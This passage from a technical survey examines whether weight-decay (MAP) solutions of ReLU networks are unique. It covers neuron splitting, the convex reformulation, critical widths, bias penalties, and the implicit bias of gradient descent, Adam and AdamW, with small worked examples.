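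### One fixed parameterisation

Qiu and colleagues also argue that a penalty that depends on a network's coordinates may still work well, because nobody changes the coordinates during training and people developed today's architectures and training methods in the standard ones. The small gains of L-MAP suggest that this dependence reduces accuracy only slightly.

This is a good reply for prediction, because validation tests the combination of coordinates, penalty and λ, and prediction does not require the result to be the most probable estimate. The reply is weaker for claims about the weights. In the regression, (1, 2) is the most probable estimate only if the prior variances are equal in the chosen units, and we could not detect a poor choice of variances or units from the validation error at x = (2, 4).

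Implementations also differ in the coordinates they use for the weights. Some store a layer's weights as V and compute with W = V/√n, where n is the width of the preceding layer. The two forms can compute the same functions, but a penalty of (λ/2)‖V‖² equals (λn/2)‖W‖². For a width of 512, the same weight decay setting therefore gives W a prior variance 512 times smaller than if the penalty applied to W directly. To interpret a MAP estimate of the weights, one needs to know the penalty, the coordinates in which it applies and the scale of the inputs, and should check whether the conclusion holds under another reasonable choice.

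## Checking whether the penalised solution is unique

Weight decay gave the two-weight network a single MAP estimate, with both weights equal to √0.9 ≈ 0.949. Adding one spare neuron can replace this single estimate with a continuum of MAP estimates.

### Splitting a neuron

Add a second hidden neuron to the two-weight network,

f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x) + w₄·max(0, w₃x),

and keep the observation x = 1, y = 1 and the penalty λ = 0.1. If the new neuron has zero weights, the objective is 0.095 as before, and no other setting does better. Now choose any c between 0 and 1, and set

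w₁ = w₂ = √(0.9c) and w₃ = w₄ = √(0.9(1 − c)).

The output at x = 1 is 0.9c + 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9, and the sum of squared weights is 1.8c + 1.8(1 − c) = 1.8. Neither depends on c, so every c gives a MAP estimate. The incoming weights (w₁, w₃) trace a quarter circle from (0.949, 0) to (0, 0.949), which connects the two orderings of the neurons. The posterior density is constant along this arc, but the probability near each point on it also depends on how the density falls off away from the arc.

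The same construction works for any ReLU neuron. Multiplying all its weights by √c, and those of a parallel copy by √(1 − c), preserves the function and the sum of squares. With k copies, k − 1 of the factors can be chosen freely. Weight decay removes the scaling freedom within each neuron, but it penalises one large neuron and the several small ones that could replace it equally. A single neuron with weights of 0.949 can become 100 copies with weights of 0.095, so a small weight in a wide network is poor evidence that a connection is unimportant.

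The L1 penalty is lower for the unsplit network, because the sum of absolute weights is 1.90 for the single neuron and 2.68 for two equal copies.

### The convex reformulation

To check for ties other than splits, we can rewrite the training problem as a convex one. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) showed that the two problems are equivalent for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and weight decay, provided the network is wide enough. In *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*, Mishkin and Pilanci (2023) used the convex form to describe all the optimal weights.

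We can write the network as a sum of neurons αⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x), with a constant 1 appended to every input so that wⱼ includes the bias. The rewriting takes four steps.

1. Combine each neuron's weights. At an optimum the neuron is balanced, so its part of the penalty is λ‖wⱼ‖|αⱼ|. If uⱼ = |αⱼ|wⱼ, the neuron contributes ±max(0, uⱼ·x) and its penalty is λ‖uⱼ‖. Call ‖uⱼ‖ the size of the neuron.
2. List the activation patterns. A pattern records which training inputs activate a neuron, and n inputs allow only finitely many patterns. The vectors u with a given pattern form a convex cone, and within it the neuron's training outputs are linear in u.
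3. Merge neurons that share a pattern and an output sign by adding their vectors. The training outputs stay the same. By the triangle inequality the penalty cannot rise, and it falls unless the vectors are parallel.
4. Minimise the loss plus λ times the total length of the remaining vectors, one for each pattern and sign, with each vector confined to its cone.

The last problem is convex because the outputs are now linear in the unknowns. In terms of the original weights, each neuron has incoming weights u/√‖u‖ and outgoing weight ±√‖u‖.

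Step 3 removes the splits. For the network with a spare neuron, the convex problem has the single solution u = 0.9, which corresponds to the whole quarter circle. Mishkin and Pilanci call such a network "p-unique", meaning unique up to permutations and splits.

Solving the full convex problem is practical only when the inputs have low rank, because the number of patterns grows quickly with rank. For 100 inputs in general position, there are 200 patterns if each input has two coordinates (including the appended 1) and about 3.8 trillion if each has ten. The reformulation is therefore more useful for reasoning about optimal networks than for training them.

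### The polytope of optimal solutions

If the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is, every optimum of the convex problem gives the same fitted values (the outputs on the training inputs). The proof is the midpoint argument used for linear regression, except that the strict convexity comes from the loss instead of the penalty.

For squared error, let rᵢ be the residual on training input i, the target minus the fitted value. Adding a very small neuron with unit direction u changes the loss at a rate given by the score

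S(u) = Σ rᵢ·max(0, u·xᵢ).

A neuron of size s with a positive output lowers the loss by about s·S(u) and raises the penalty by λs. So at an optimum, no direction can have a score above λ, and every direction the network uses must have a score of exactly λ. For neurons with negative outputs, the limit is −λ. Within one activation pattern, the score is linear in u, so at most one unit direction reaches each limit, which leaves a finite list of candidate directions.

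An optimal network assigns non-negative sizes to these candidates so that their outputs add up to the fitted values ŷᵢ. Every such assignment is optimal because they all have the same fit and the same total size. In the sum Σ rᵢŷᵢ of residuals times fitted values, each neuron contributes λ times its size, so the total size is always Σ rᵢŷᵢ/λ. The possible sizes form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides such as a point, a segment or a polygon. The corresponding set in weight space is curved because the network's weights scale with the square roots of the sizes.

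Mishkin and Pilanci derive a test from this description. Each candidate direction that appears in at least one optimal network has a vector of outputs on the training inputs. The convex problem has a unique solution exactly when these vectors are linearly independent.

### An example with three tied neurons

In their work on convex duality, Kim and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, −√3 and √3, both with target 1. The network has one hidden layer with penalised biases, and λ = 0.1.

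The first case is a constant neuron, whose incoming weight is zero, so it outputs the same value p everywhere. Its size is p, and the objective is (1 − p)² + 0.1p, which has its minimum, 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975, at p = 0.95. The neuron's bias and outgoing weight are then both √0.95 ≈ 0.975.

A neuron with unit direction (√3/2, 1/2), where the second entry is the bias, outputs 3/2 + 1/2 = 2 at x = √3. At x = −√3 the sum is −1, so the output is 0. At x = √3 the neuron produces twice the output of a constant neuron of the same size, so a size of 0.475 gives the required 0.95. Its mirror image, also of size 0.475, fits the other point. The pair has the same total size (0.95) and the same fitted values as the constant neuron, so its objective is also 0.0975.

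The scores confirm that all three directions are candidates. Both residuals are 0.05, so the constant direction scores 0.05 × (1 + 1) = 0.1 and each one-sided direction scores 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Every other direction scores less. We can also mix the three neurons. For any t between 0 and ½, the function

f(x) = 0.95·[1 − 2t + t·max(0, (1 + √3x)/2) + t·max(0, (1 − √3x)/2)]

has the minimum objective. All these functions output 0.95 at both training inputs, but at x = 0 the output ranges from 0.95 for t = 0 to 0.475 for t = ½. At x = 10 it ranges from 0.95 to 4.35.

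| Hidden neurons | Optimal weights | Optimal functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single point, the constant neuron | t = 0 |
| 2 | An arc of splits of the constant neuron, and two isolated points for the two orderings of the one-sided pair | t = 0 and t = ½ |
| 3 | One connected set | Every t from 0 to ½ |

With one hidden neuron, the network is over-parameterised because it has three parameters and is fitted to only two observations, but its MAP estimate is unique. Adding two more neurons lowers neither the loss nor the penalty, but it allows several different functions to reach the same minimum. Kim and colleagues also trained networks with three and five hidden neurons on this problem. Gradient descent found several of these functions, and in some runs it stopped at a worse local minimum.

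The tie depends on the exact inputs. With inputs ±s and s above 1, a one-sided unit neuron produces √(1 + s²) at its point, while a constant unit neuron produces a total of 2. These are equal only if s = √3. The only optimum is the constant function for s = 1.5 and the one-sided pair for s = 2. Changing a target does not break the tie in this way. If the target at √3 becomes 1.2, for example, the residuals are still 0.05 and both solutions remain optimal.

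### How the solution set changes with width

Kim and colleagues prove that as a network widens, its set of optimal weights goes through the same kinds of change for any dataset, if the loss is strictly convex and the network has one output. The stages depend on two critical widths. An optimal network is irreducible if, after merging, its neurons' output vectors on the training inputs are linearly independent. The lower critical width m* is the number of neurons in the smallest irreducible optimal network, and the upper critical width M* is the number in the largest.

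In the example, the constant neuron alone is irreducible, so m* = 1. The one-sided pair has output vectors (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are independent, so M* = 2. Adding the constant neuron's vector (1, 1) makes the set dependent, because (0, 2) + (2, 0) = 2·(1, 1). So we can remove two units of size from the constant neuron for every unit we add to each of the others, without changing the fit or the total size. Mishkin and Pilanci's pruning algorithm uses such a dependency to shift size between neurons until one disappears, and repeats this until the remaining output vectors are independent.

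As the width m grows, the set of optimal weights passes through five stages:

1. At m = m*, it is a finite set of points.
2. From m = m* + 1, some solutions lie on continuous paths, because there is room to split a neuron.
3. At m = M*, the set is still disconnected, and at least one solution is isolated.
4. From m = M* + 1, no solution is isolated, and a path of optimal networks connects each solution to all its reorderings.
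5. From m = min(m* + M*, n + 1), the whole set is connected.

Some stages can coincide. In the example, the second and third stages both occur at width 2, and the last two both begin at width 3. The two-weight network has m* = M* = 1, so its solution set is connected as soon as it has a second neuron, as we saw with the quarter circle. A connected solution set can therefore contain one function or many.

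At most n vectors of length n can be linearly independent, so M* cannot exceed n. Any network with more hidden neurons than training examples therefore has a continuum of MAP estimates, unless the penalty is so strong that zero is the only optimum. Kim and colleagues also prove that, for such widths, there is a path from any starting weights to any optimal weights along which the objective never increases.

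One can compute both widths by testing which subsets of the candidate directions are independent and which can produce the fitted values. The number of subsets grows exponentially, so this is feasible only for small problems. The bound of n needs no computation.

### Fitted values, function and weights

A claim that "the solution is unique" can mean that the fitted values, the function or the weights are unique. Unique fitted values do not guarantee a unique function, and a unique function does not guarantee unique weights.

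The fitted values are unique if the loss is strictly convex and the network has at least m* neurons. With fewer neurons, they may not be unique even if the loss is strictly convex. For example, a single neuron without a bias can fit only one of two points with inputs 1 and −1 and target 1. A positive incoming weight fits the first point and a negative one fits the second. With λ = 0.1, both choices have an objective of 0.595, but their fitted values differ, at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). A second neuron removes this ambiguity because the network can then fit both points.

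The function may still vary between and beyond the training inputs. Mishkin and Pilanci measured how much this affects test accuracy by searching the set of optimal networks for each of ten small classification datasets. All the networks they compared on a dataset had the same fitted values and the same sum of squared weights. On a dataset about horses with colic, the median test accuracy ranged from 59% to 85%, depending on how they chose among the optimal networks. The range was at least 20 percentage points on four of the ten datasets. The highest accuracies often came from using the test data to choose the network, so they show how much the optima differ, not what one could achieve in practice.

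On eight datasets, choosing by validation error gave a lower median test accuracy than choosing the optimal network with the smallest norm in the convex problem. On two others, the median was the same. Choosing the smallest norm adds a criterion to weight decay. Among merged optimal networks, it selects the one with the lowest sum of fourth powers of the neurons' incoming and outgoing norms.

Making the penalty weaker does not remove ties either. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, the penalised solutions stay bounded as λ goes to zero and can approach only minimum-norm solutions. If there are several of these, the theorem does not determine which one they approach. In the example with inputs ±√3, the tied functions for λ → 0 all fit both points exactly, but their values at x = 0 can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

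### One-dimensional inputs and the bias penalty

For one-dimensional inputs, we can express the penalty in terms of the function. A neuron α·max(0, ax + b) has a kink at x₀ = −b/a, where the slope changes by |αa|. With a penalised bias, its size is

|α|√(a² + b²) = |αa|·√(1 + x₀²).

A kink's cost is therefore its change of slope times √(1 + x₀²), which grows with its distance from the origin. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, proved the general formula. They allow the network a free linear term, a₀x + b₀, whose two coefficients have no penalty. The lowest cost of representing a function f, measured as half the sum of squared weights, is then

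∫ √(1 + x²) d|f″|(x).

For a piecewise linear function, the integral is a sum over kinks. If the biases have no penalty, the factor √(1 + x²) disappears and the integral depends only on the total change of slope.

This factor distinguishes between functions that would otherwise have the same penalty. For example, joining the points (−2, 1), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) with straight lines gives two kinks, at x = −1 and x = 1, each with a slope change of 1. The function |x| − 1 also fits the points, with a single kink at x = 0 and a slope change of 2. If the biases are not penalised, the penalty is 2 for both functions and for every weighted average of them, so the prediction at x = 0 can be anything from −1 to 0. If the biases are penalised, the penalty is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 for the function with two kinks and still 2 for |x| − 1, so |x| − 1 is the only minimum-norm function.

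The reason is that the factor √(1 + x²) is strictly convex. Suppose that two kinks bend the function in the same direction and no training input lies between them. Replacing them with one kink at their average position, weighted by slope change, leaves the function unchanged outside the interval between them. This merge lowers the penalty if the factor is strictly convex, but not if it is constant. Merging alone does not prove uniqueness, because the slopes at the training inputs can still vary. Boursier and Flammarion complete the proof by treating these slopes as the steps of a dynamic program. They show that with penalised biases and a free linear term, every dataset with distinct one-dimensional inputs has exactly one minimum-norm function.

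That function often has the fewest possible kinks. Boursier and Flammarion prove this when no six consecutive points form a convex or concave stretch, leaving aside stretches with three points in a line. They also trained networks with 200 hidden neurons. Penalising the biases produced a function with two kinks, the fewest possible for that dataset, while training without the bias penalty spread the neurons out and added a visible third kink.

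This theorem establishes uniqueness only for the function, and the weights remain ambiguous. Besides splitting a neuron, one can reverse it without changing the function or the penalty, because the unpenalised linear term absorbs the difference. The best solution's penalty can also be only slightly lower than that of an alternative. If we move the four points 10 units to the right, the penalty is 20.101 for the two kinks and 20.100 for the single kink, a difference that would hardly affect training. Centring the inputs before training makes the bias penalty more effective at breaking such ties.

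Fitting several outputs at once can also make the function unique. Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, studied one-dimensional inputs with a free linear term, unpenalised biases and at least n² hidden neurons. Joining the points with straight lines is always a minimum-norm solution. It is the only one unless, at two neighbouring training inputs, the vectors of slope changes are both non-zero and point in the same direction. With one output, this exception is common because it only requires two neighbouring slope changes to have the same sign, as in the four points above. With two or more outputs, the datasets where it occurs form a set of zero volume.

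Suppose we add a second output to the four points, with targets 0, 0, 2 and 2. The slope changes at −1 and 1 are then (1, 1) and (1, −1), which point in different directions. The first output must now be 0 at x = 0, whereas the bias penalty gave −1. Adding the output and penalising the biases each make the function unique, but they give values at opposite ends of the original range, so uniqueness alone is not evidence that the function is right.

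### Ties that a bias penalty does not remove

Boursier and Flammarion's theorem needs the unpenalised linear term. The example with inputs ±√3 has penalised biases but no such term, and its minimum-norm function is not unique. With the term, the constant function 1 would have zero penalty and be the only solution.

Kim and colleagues construct infinitely many datasets of this kind for every n ≥ 2. In one with five points, six candidate directions tie. Six vectors with five entries each are always linearly dependent, so we can shift size between the neurons without changing the fit. Boursier and Flammarion had found in their experiments that omitting the linear term made little difference. Such experiments would rarely reveal the ties if ties occur only when the inputs satisfy an exact equation, as in the example.

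The theorem also fails in two dimensions. Kim and colleagues prove that some datasets with two-dimensional inputs have several minimum-norm functions despite a free linear term, both with penalised biases and without any biases. The case without biases is easy to check. Let the inputs be the corners of an equilateral triangle,

p₁ = (1, 0), p₂ = (−½, √3/2) and p₃ = (−½, −√3/2),

all with target 1. For each k, the function

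fₖ(x) = 3·max(0, pₖ·x) − 2pₖ·x

equals 3 − 2 = 1 at pₖ and 0 + 1 = 1 at the other two corners. It uses one neuron of size 3. No solution can cost less, because the targets add up to 3, the linear term adds up to zero over the three corners, and a neuron of size 1 adds at most 1. The three functions therefore tie, as do their mixtures. At (−1, 0), f₁ predicts 2 while f₂ and f₃ predict 0.5.

### How rare are the ties?

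In all these examples with penalised or absent biases, the tie requires an exact relation between the inputs. In the triangle, moving one corner slightly generally leaves a single optimal direction, up to reversal. Kim and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the datasets with more than one minimum-norm function form a set of zero volume. They reason that a tie needs more directions to reach the maximum score than one would expect for typical data. The conjecture cannot extend to single-output networks with unpenalised biases, because small changes to the four points above leave the tie in place.

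Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, made progress on a related question. They allow infinitely many neurons and prove that every optimal network nevertheless uses only finitely many directions. They then give two conditions that together guarantee a unique solution, up to splits and reorderings:

- The score reaches its limit only at the directions the network uses.
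- The output vectors of those directions are linearly independent.

One can check the first condition on a finite list, because each activation pattern allows at most one candidate for each sign. The second condition holds if, for each direction, some training input activates only that direction. For inputs ±√3, the constant neuron meets the second condition but not the first, because the one-sided directions also reach the limit. For inputs ±1.5, those directions reach only 90% of the limit, so the constant function is the unique optimum.

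If a network meets both conditions for exact fitting, and a further condition for any neuron that lies exactly on the boundary between patterns, its solution is also stable. With a small penalty and correspondingly small noise in the targets, the number of directions stays the same and the weights of the merged network change only slightly. Del Grande and colleagues say their uniqueness conditions are probably not sharp. The result can establish uniqueness for a particular dataset, but it does not show that almost every dataset meets the conditions, so it does not prove the conjecture.

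### A checklist

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and weight decay, we can check uniqueness in the following order.

1. **Width.** With more hidden neurons than training examples, the optimal weights form a continuum unless they are all zero, and no further test of the individual weights is necessary. With fewer neurons, isolated solutions are possible, but so are different fitted values if the width is below m*.
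2. **Bias penalty and input dimension.** The table gives the known results for the minimum-norm function when the network is wide enough.

| Inputs and outputs | Biases | Free linear term | Minimum-norm function |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional, one output | Penalised | Yes | Always unique |
| One-dimensional, one output | Penalised | No | Ties exist, conjectured to have zero volume |
| One-dimensional, one output | Unpenalised | Yes | Ties are common |
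| One-dimensional, several outputs | Unpenalised | Yes | Unique for almost all datasets |
| Two-dimensional, one output | Penalised or absent | Yes | Ties exist |

3. **The trained network.** Merge parallel neurons whose outputs have the same sign, and test whether the remaining output vectors on the training inputs are linearly independent. If they are dependent and the network is optimal, size can move between its neurons, which usually changes the function.
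4. **Unused directions.** If the vectors are independent, compute the scores of the other candidate directions. A score equal to the limit means that uniqueness is not certain, and a score just below it means that a quite different function may be almost as good. In high dimensions there are too many candidates to check them all, so a partial search can find a possible tie but cannot rule one out.

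## Allowing for what the training algorithm selects

Even if the penalised objective has a unique minimum, training may end somewhere else. Training often uses little or no penalty, stops before the weights settle, or reaches only a local minimum. In these cases, the starting point, the optimiser and the stopping time also affect the final weights. Researchers call this implicit regularisation, or implicit bias.

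### Gradient descent on linear regression

With squared error, one step of gradient descent on a linear model is

w ← w + η Σ rᵢxᵢ,

where η is the step size and rᵢ is the residual on input xᵢ. Every step is a combination of the inputs, so the weights can move away from their starting point w₀ only within the span of the inputs. Suppose training reaches an exact fit w*. Any other exact fit is w* + v, where v·xᵢ = 0 for every input. Then v is perpendicular to w* − w₀, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

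‖w* + v − w₀‖² = ‖w* − w₀‖² + ‖v‖².

Gradient descent therefore ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives the same result for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

In the one-observation regression, the only input is (1, 2). Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution. Training that starts at (3, 0) moves along (3, 0) + a(1, 2) and fits the observation when 3 + 5a = 5, so it ends at (3.4, 0.8). At the new input (1, 0), the two estimates predict 1 and 3.4.

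Weight decay removes this dependence on the starting weights, but slowly. The starting weights (3, 0) are the sum of 0.6·(1, 2) and (2.4, −1.2), and the second part has no effect on the training output. With λ = 0.1, gradient flow brings the first part to its final value at rate 5.1 and shrinks the second at rate 0.1. After one unit of time the weights are (3.15, 0.87) and the output is 4.89, almost its final value of 4.90. The weights are still far from the MAP estimate of (0.98, 1.96), because the second part takes 46 units of time to fall to 1% of its initial size. So a training error that has stopped falling isn't evidence that the weights have reached the MAP estimate.

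Stopping training early can have a similar effect to a penalty. Without weight decay, gradient flow from (0, 0) reaches (1 − exp(−5t))·(1, 2) at time t. Stopping at t = 0.36 gives (0.83, 1.67), the MAP estimate for λ = 1. With more data, the match is only approximate. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue e, early stopping multiplies the least-squares value by 1 − exp(−et), while weight decay multiplies it by e/(e + λ), so no single λ gives a match in every direction.

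### The starting point as the centre of a prior

The MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior with mean w₀ and equal variances also converges to the exact fit closest to w₀ as the noise goes to zero. Starting the regression at (3, 0) therefore gives the same estimate, in that limit, as centring the prior at (3, 0).

If we draw the starting point at random from a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the end point is a posterior sample. In the regression with prior variance 1, the end point is (1, 2) plus a random multiple of (−2, 1), distributed exactly as in the noise-free posterior. With noisy data, we must also add random noise to the targets and keep a penalty centred on the prior draw. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses this method, called "sample-then-optimise". *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025)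 explains that the method carries over to a network if training changes only the last layer, because the output is linear in those weights.

This reading fails if we change the optimiser. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient, so it changes every weight by the same amount. From (0, 0) it raises both weights equally and ends at (1.67, 1.67), the exact fit with the smallest maximum weight. That point is outside the span of the input.

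It also fails for non-linear models. Without a penalty, the two-weight network stays at (−1, 1) because its neuron is inactive there. A Gaussian prior centred on (−1, 1) would instead favour the exact fit closest to that point, (0.62, 1.62).

### What gradient flow conserves

While the neuron in the two-weight network is active, the residual is r = 1 − w₁w₂, and gradient flow changes w₁ at rate r·w₂ and w₂ at rate r·w₁. Therefore

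d/dt (w₁² − w₂²) = 2r·w₁w₂ − 2r·w₁w₂ = 0.

If training starts at (2, 0.1), the difference w₁² − w₂² stays at 4 − 0.01 = 3.99. Since w₁w₂ = 1 at the end of training, the weights end at about (2.06, 0.49) rather than at the minimum-norm solution (1, 1).

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved the general law that, for every hidden ReLU neuron and any differentiable loss, gradient flow conserves the squared norm of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the corresponding law for whole layers from the rescaling symmetry. Rescaling does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along the rescaling direction, and only such a component could change the difference between the squared norms.

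If all the initial weights are small, the conserved difference is small too, and the layers stay nearly balanced. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves a similar result for networks that represent tensors: if the initial weights have the smallest norm of any that represent the same tensor, the weights keep this property throughout gradient flow. The final weights then have the smallest norm of any that represent the function found by training, but a different function that also fits the data exactly may have weights with a smaller norm.

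Real training takes finite steps. In the two-weight network, each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r². The first step from (2, 0.1) with η = 0.1 therefore reduces it by 0.64%. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) also find conserved quantities for attention layers and residual networks. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step, conserves these quantities only approximately. Under suitable assumptions, they bound the error by a constant times the squared step size.

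Weight decay shrinks the difference in proportion to e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.1, the two-weight network fits the observation within about one unit of time, but the difference takes 23 units to fall to 1% of its initial value. Both weights are close to 0.949, as in the MAP estimate, only after that longer time.

The conserved quantity depends on the optimiser. Sign descent conserves |w₁| − |w₂|, so from (2, 0.1) it ends at (2.33, 0.43). Marcotte and her co-authors treat sign descent as a simplified version of Adam, the standard optimiser for large models. They searched numerically for quantities that sign descent conserves in larger two-layer linear networks and found none.

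### Maximum margins in classification

If a classifier trained with the logistic loss and no penalty separates its training classes perfectly, its weights grow without limit, so only their direction can converge. For linear classifiers, Vardi's survey reports that gradient flow converges to the maximum-margin direction. This is the direction of the shortest weight vector w with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example, where the label yᵢ is 1 or −1.

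The limit direction does not depend on the starting weights, but convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with label 1, so the limit direction is (1, 2). Weights that start at (3, 0) are 63 degrees away from it. Because the weights grow only with the logarithm of time, the angle is still 21 degrees after a million units of time under gradient flow.

For deeper networks, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) and later work give a weaker result. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks qualify if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first hidden layer. If gradient flow reaches a low enough loss, the weights converge in direction to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

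minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ; w) ≥ 1 for every i.

A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for an optimum, much as a point with zero gradient does in an unconstrained problem. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a KKT point may not even be a local optimum. So this theorem does not justify describing trained weights as the minimum-norm classifier.

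The norm in the problem also depends on the optimiser. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent with momentum favours weights with a small Euclidean norm, while Adam favours weights whose largest absolute value is small. Muon, which orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix, favours matrices whose largest singular value is small. The proofs assume a decaying learning rate, a smooth activation such as the square of ReLU, weights whose direction converges, and a margin that stays positive. They also omit the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator.

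### The size of the initial weights

Before training reaches such a limit, the scale of the start can matter a great deal. Take the one-observation regression again, but write each weight as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and start all four factors at α. The initial function is zero for every α. Under gradient flow each factor changes in proportion to its own size, which gives

wᵢ = 2α²·sinh(4xᵢs),

where s is the residual accumulated over time. Solving w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 gives the end point.

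| Initial factors α | End point (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) |

With no penalty added, large starting factors lead to the minimum-norm solution, while small ones lead towards (0, 2.5), the solution that a weak L1 penalty selects. Vardi describes a similar effect for classification with networks that have diagonal weight matrices. If training stops at a fixed accuracy, large enough starting weights favour a small Euclidean norm, and the preference for sparse solutions disappears. This is the kernel regime, in which a network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights.

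### A solution that no norm describes

So far, each end point had some norm or distance that it made small, but this is not always so. Boursier and Flammarion caution that norm regularisation by the training algorithm is "not systematic" and cite three counterexamples. The one by Razin and Cohen is easy to follow. Suppose we know three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix,

top right = 1, bottom left = 1, bottom right = 0,

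and fit them with a product of two 2 × 2 matrices, a linear network with one hidden layer. The top left entry, a, is free, and a = 0 gives the smallest sum of squares.

An exact fit has determinant a·0 − 1·1 = −1, where a is the top left entry. But if the two factors start out balanced and their product has a positive determinant, gradient flow keeps the determinant positive at every finite time. The product of a and the bottom right entry must then exceed the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1 as the loss goes to zero. Since the bottom right entry approaches 0, a must grow without limit. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, even though an exact fit with a small norm exists. Relative to its size, the matrix gets ever closer to rank one, so a preference for low rank describes this case better than a preference for a small norm.

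### AdamW and the L2 penalty

For plain gradient descent, adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss has the same effect as multiplying all weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. This equivalence does not hold for Adam, which divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also divides the penalty's gradient, so weights with large gradients decay less. AdamW instead shrinks the weights in a separate operation, called decoupled weight decay.

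Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, point out that Adam with an L2 penalty, if it converges, should at least reach a stationary point of the penalised loss. For AdamW they proved a different result. If it converges when every step uses all the data, the limit is a KKT point of the problem

minimise the original loss subject to |wᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight.

The proof requires a differentiable loss and a learning rate that never increases but whose sum over training steps diverges. The weights in Adam's average of past gradients must also decay at least as fast as those in its average of squared gradients, and Xie and Li give a counterexample where this condition fails.

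In the regression with λ = 0.5, the constraint limits each weight to an absolute value of at most 2. Every exact fit between (1, 2) and (2, 1.5) meets the KKT conditions, whereas the L2 penalty gives the single estimate (0.91, 1.82). With λ = 1, no exact fit satisfies the constraint, and the only KKT point is (1, 1), which predicts 3 instead of 5. The closest Bayesian counterpart of the constraint is a uniform prior on a box, which does not favour any exact fit inside the box over another. The training dynamics can still determine which one is reached. For example, sign descent with decoupled decay of 0.5, in the limit of small steps, moves along the line of exact fits to (1.67, 1.67).

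In many runs, AdamW's limit of 1/λ on the size of each weight hardly matters. With a weight decay of λ = 0.01, weights can be as large as 100, and *On the O(√d/K^(1/4)) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ1 Norm* (2025) observes that training from small initial weights stays within the limit. But the largest of the weight decays that Kim, Kotha and colleagues found best for their language models was 3.2, which would limit every weight to 0.31.

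### Weight decay in large models

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) considers the possibility that weight decay in modern training mainly controls the dynamics rather than regularising. In AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ, so the effect fades as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. This product also determines how much of the initial weights' direct contribution remains. With an average learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, 74% remains after 10,000 steps.

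Weight decay does help large models. *AlphaDecay* (2025) trained language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and got consistently better validation results with weight decay than without it. Giving each module its own decay strength improved the results further. As in the pretraining studies above, though, the best strength depends on the length of training. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), with the learning rate fixed, a decay of 0.5 beat 0.1 in most runs, but not in the longest ones, which used 16.8 billion tokens.

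The best weight decay also depends on what happens after pretraining. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that models pretrained with larger decay gained more from later fine-tuning, so the value that gives the lowest pretraining loss may not give the best model after fine-tuning.

### Initialisation as a prior, training as sampling

Sample-then-optimise gives exact posterior samples for linear models. Some researchers think ordinary training does nearly the same for whole networks, with the distribution of initial weights as the prior. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported early evidence that SGD finds a given function about as often as uniform sampling from the weights that give zero training error would.

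Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network with two hidden layers a million times, from random starts, to separate even from odd digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. For comparison, they sampled from the Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior, and a function's two probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

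Wentworth's essay *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* argues that the weights of large networks change little during training, so gradient descent should take them roughly to the closest point of the exact-fit set. The probability of ending near a given point is then the total prior probability of the starting points for which it is the closest exact fit. If the curvature of the set hardly varies, and the prior density at the end point is representative of the density at those starting points, the end points follow the prior restricted to the exact-fit set. Wentworth calls these approximations "hand-wavy" and had not seen anyone check them directly. A commenter objects that gradient descent takes only local steps, can follow a highly curved path, and has no mechanism for staying close to its start.

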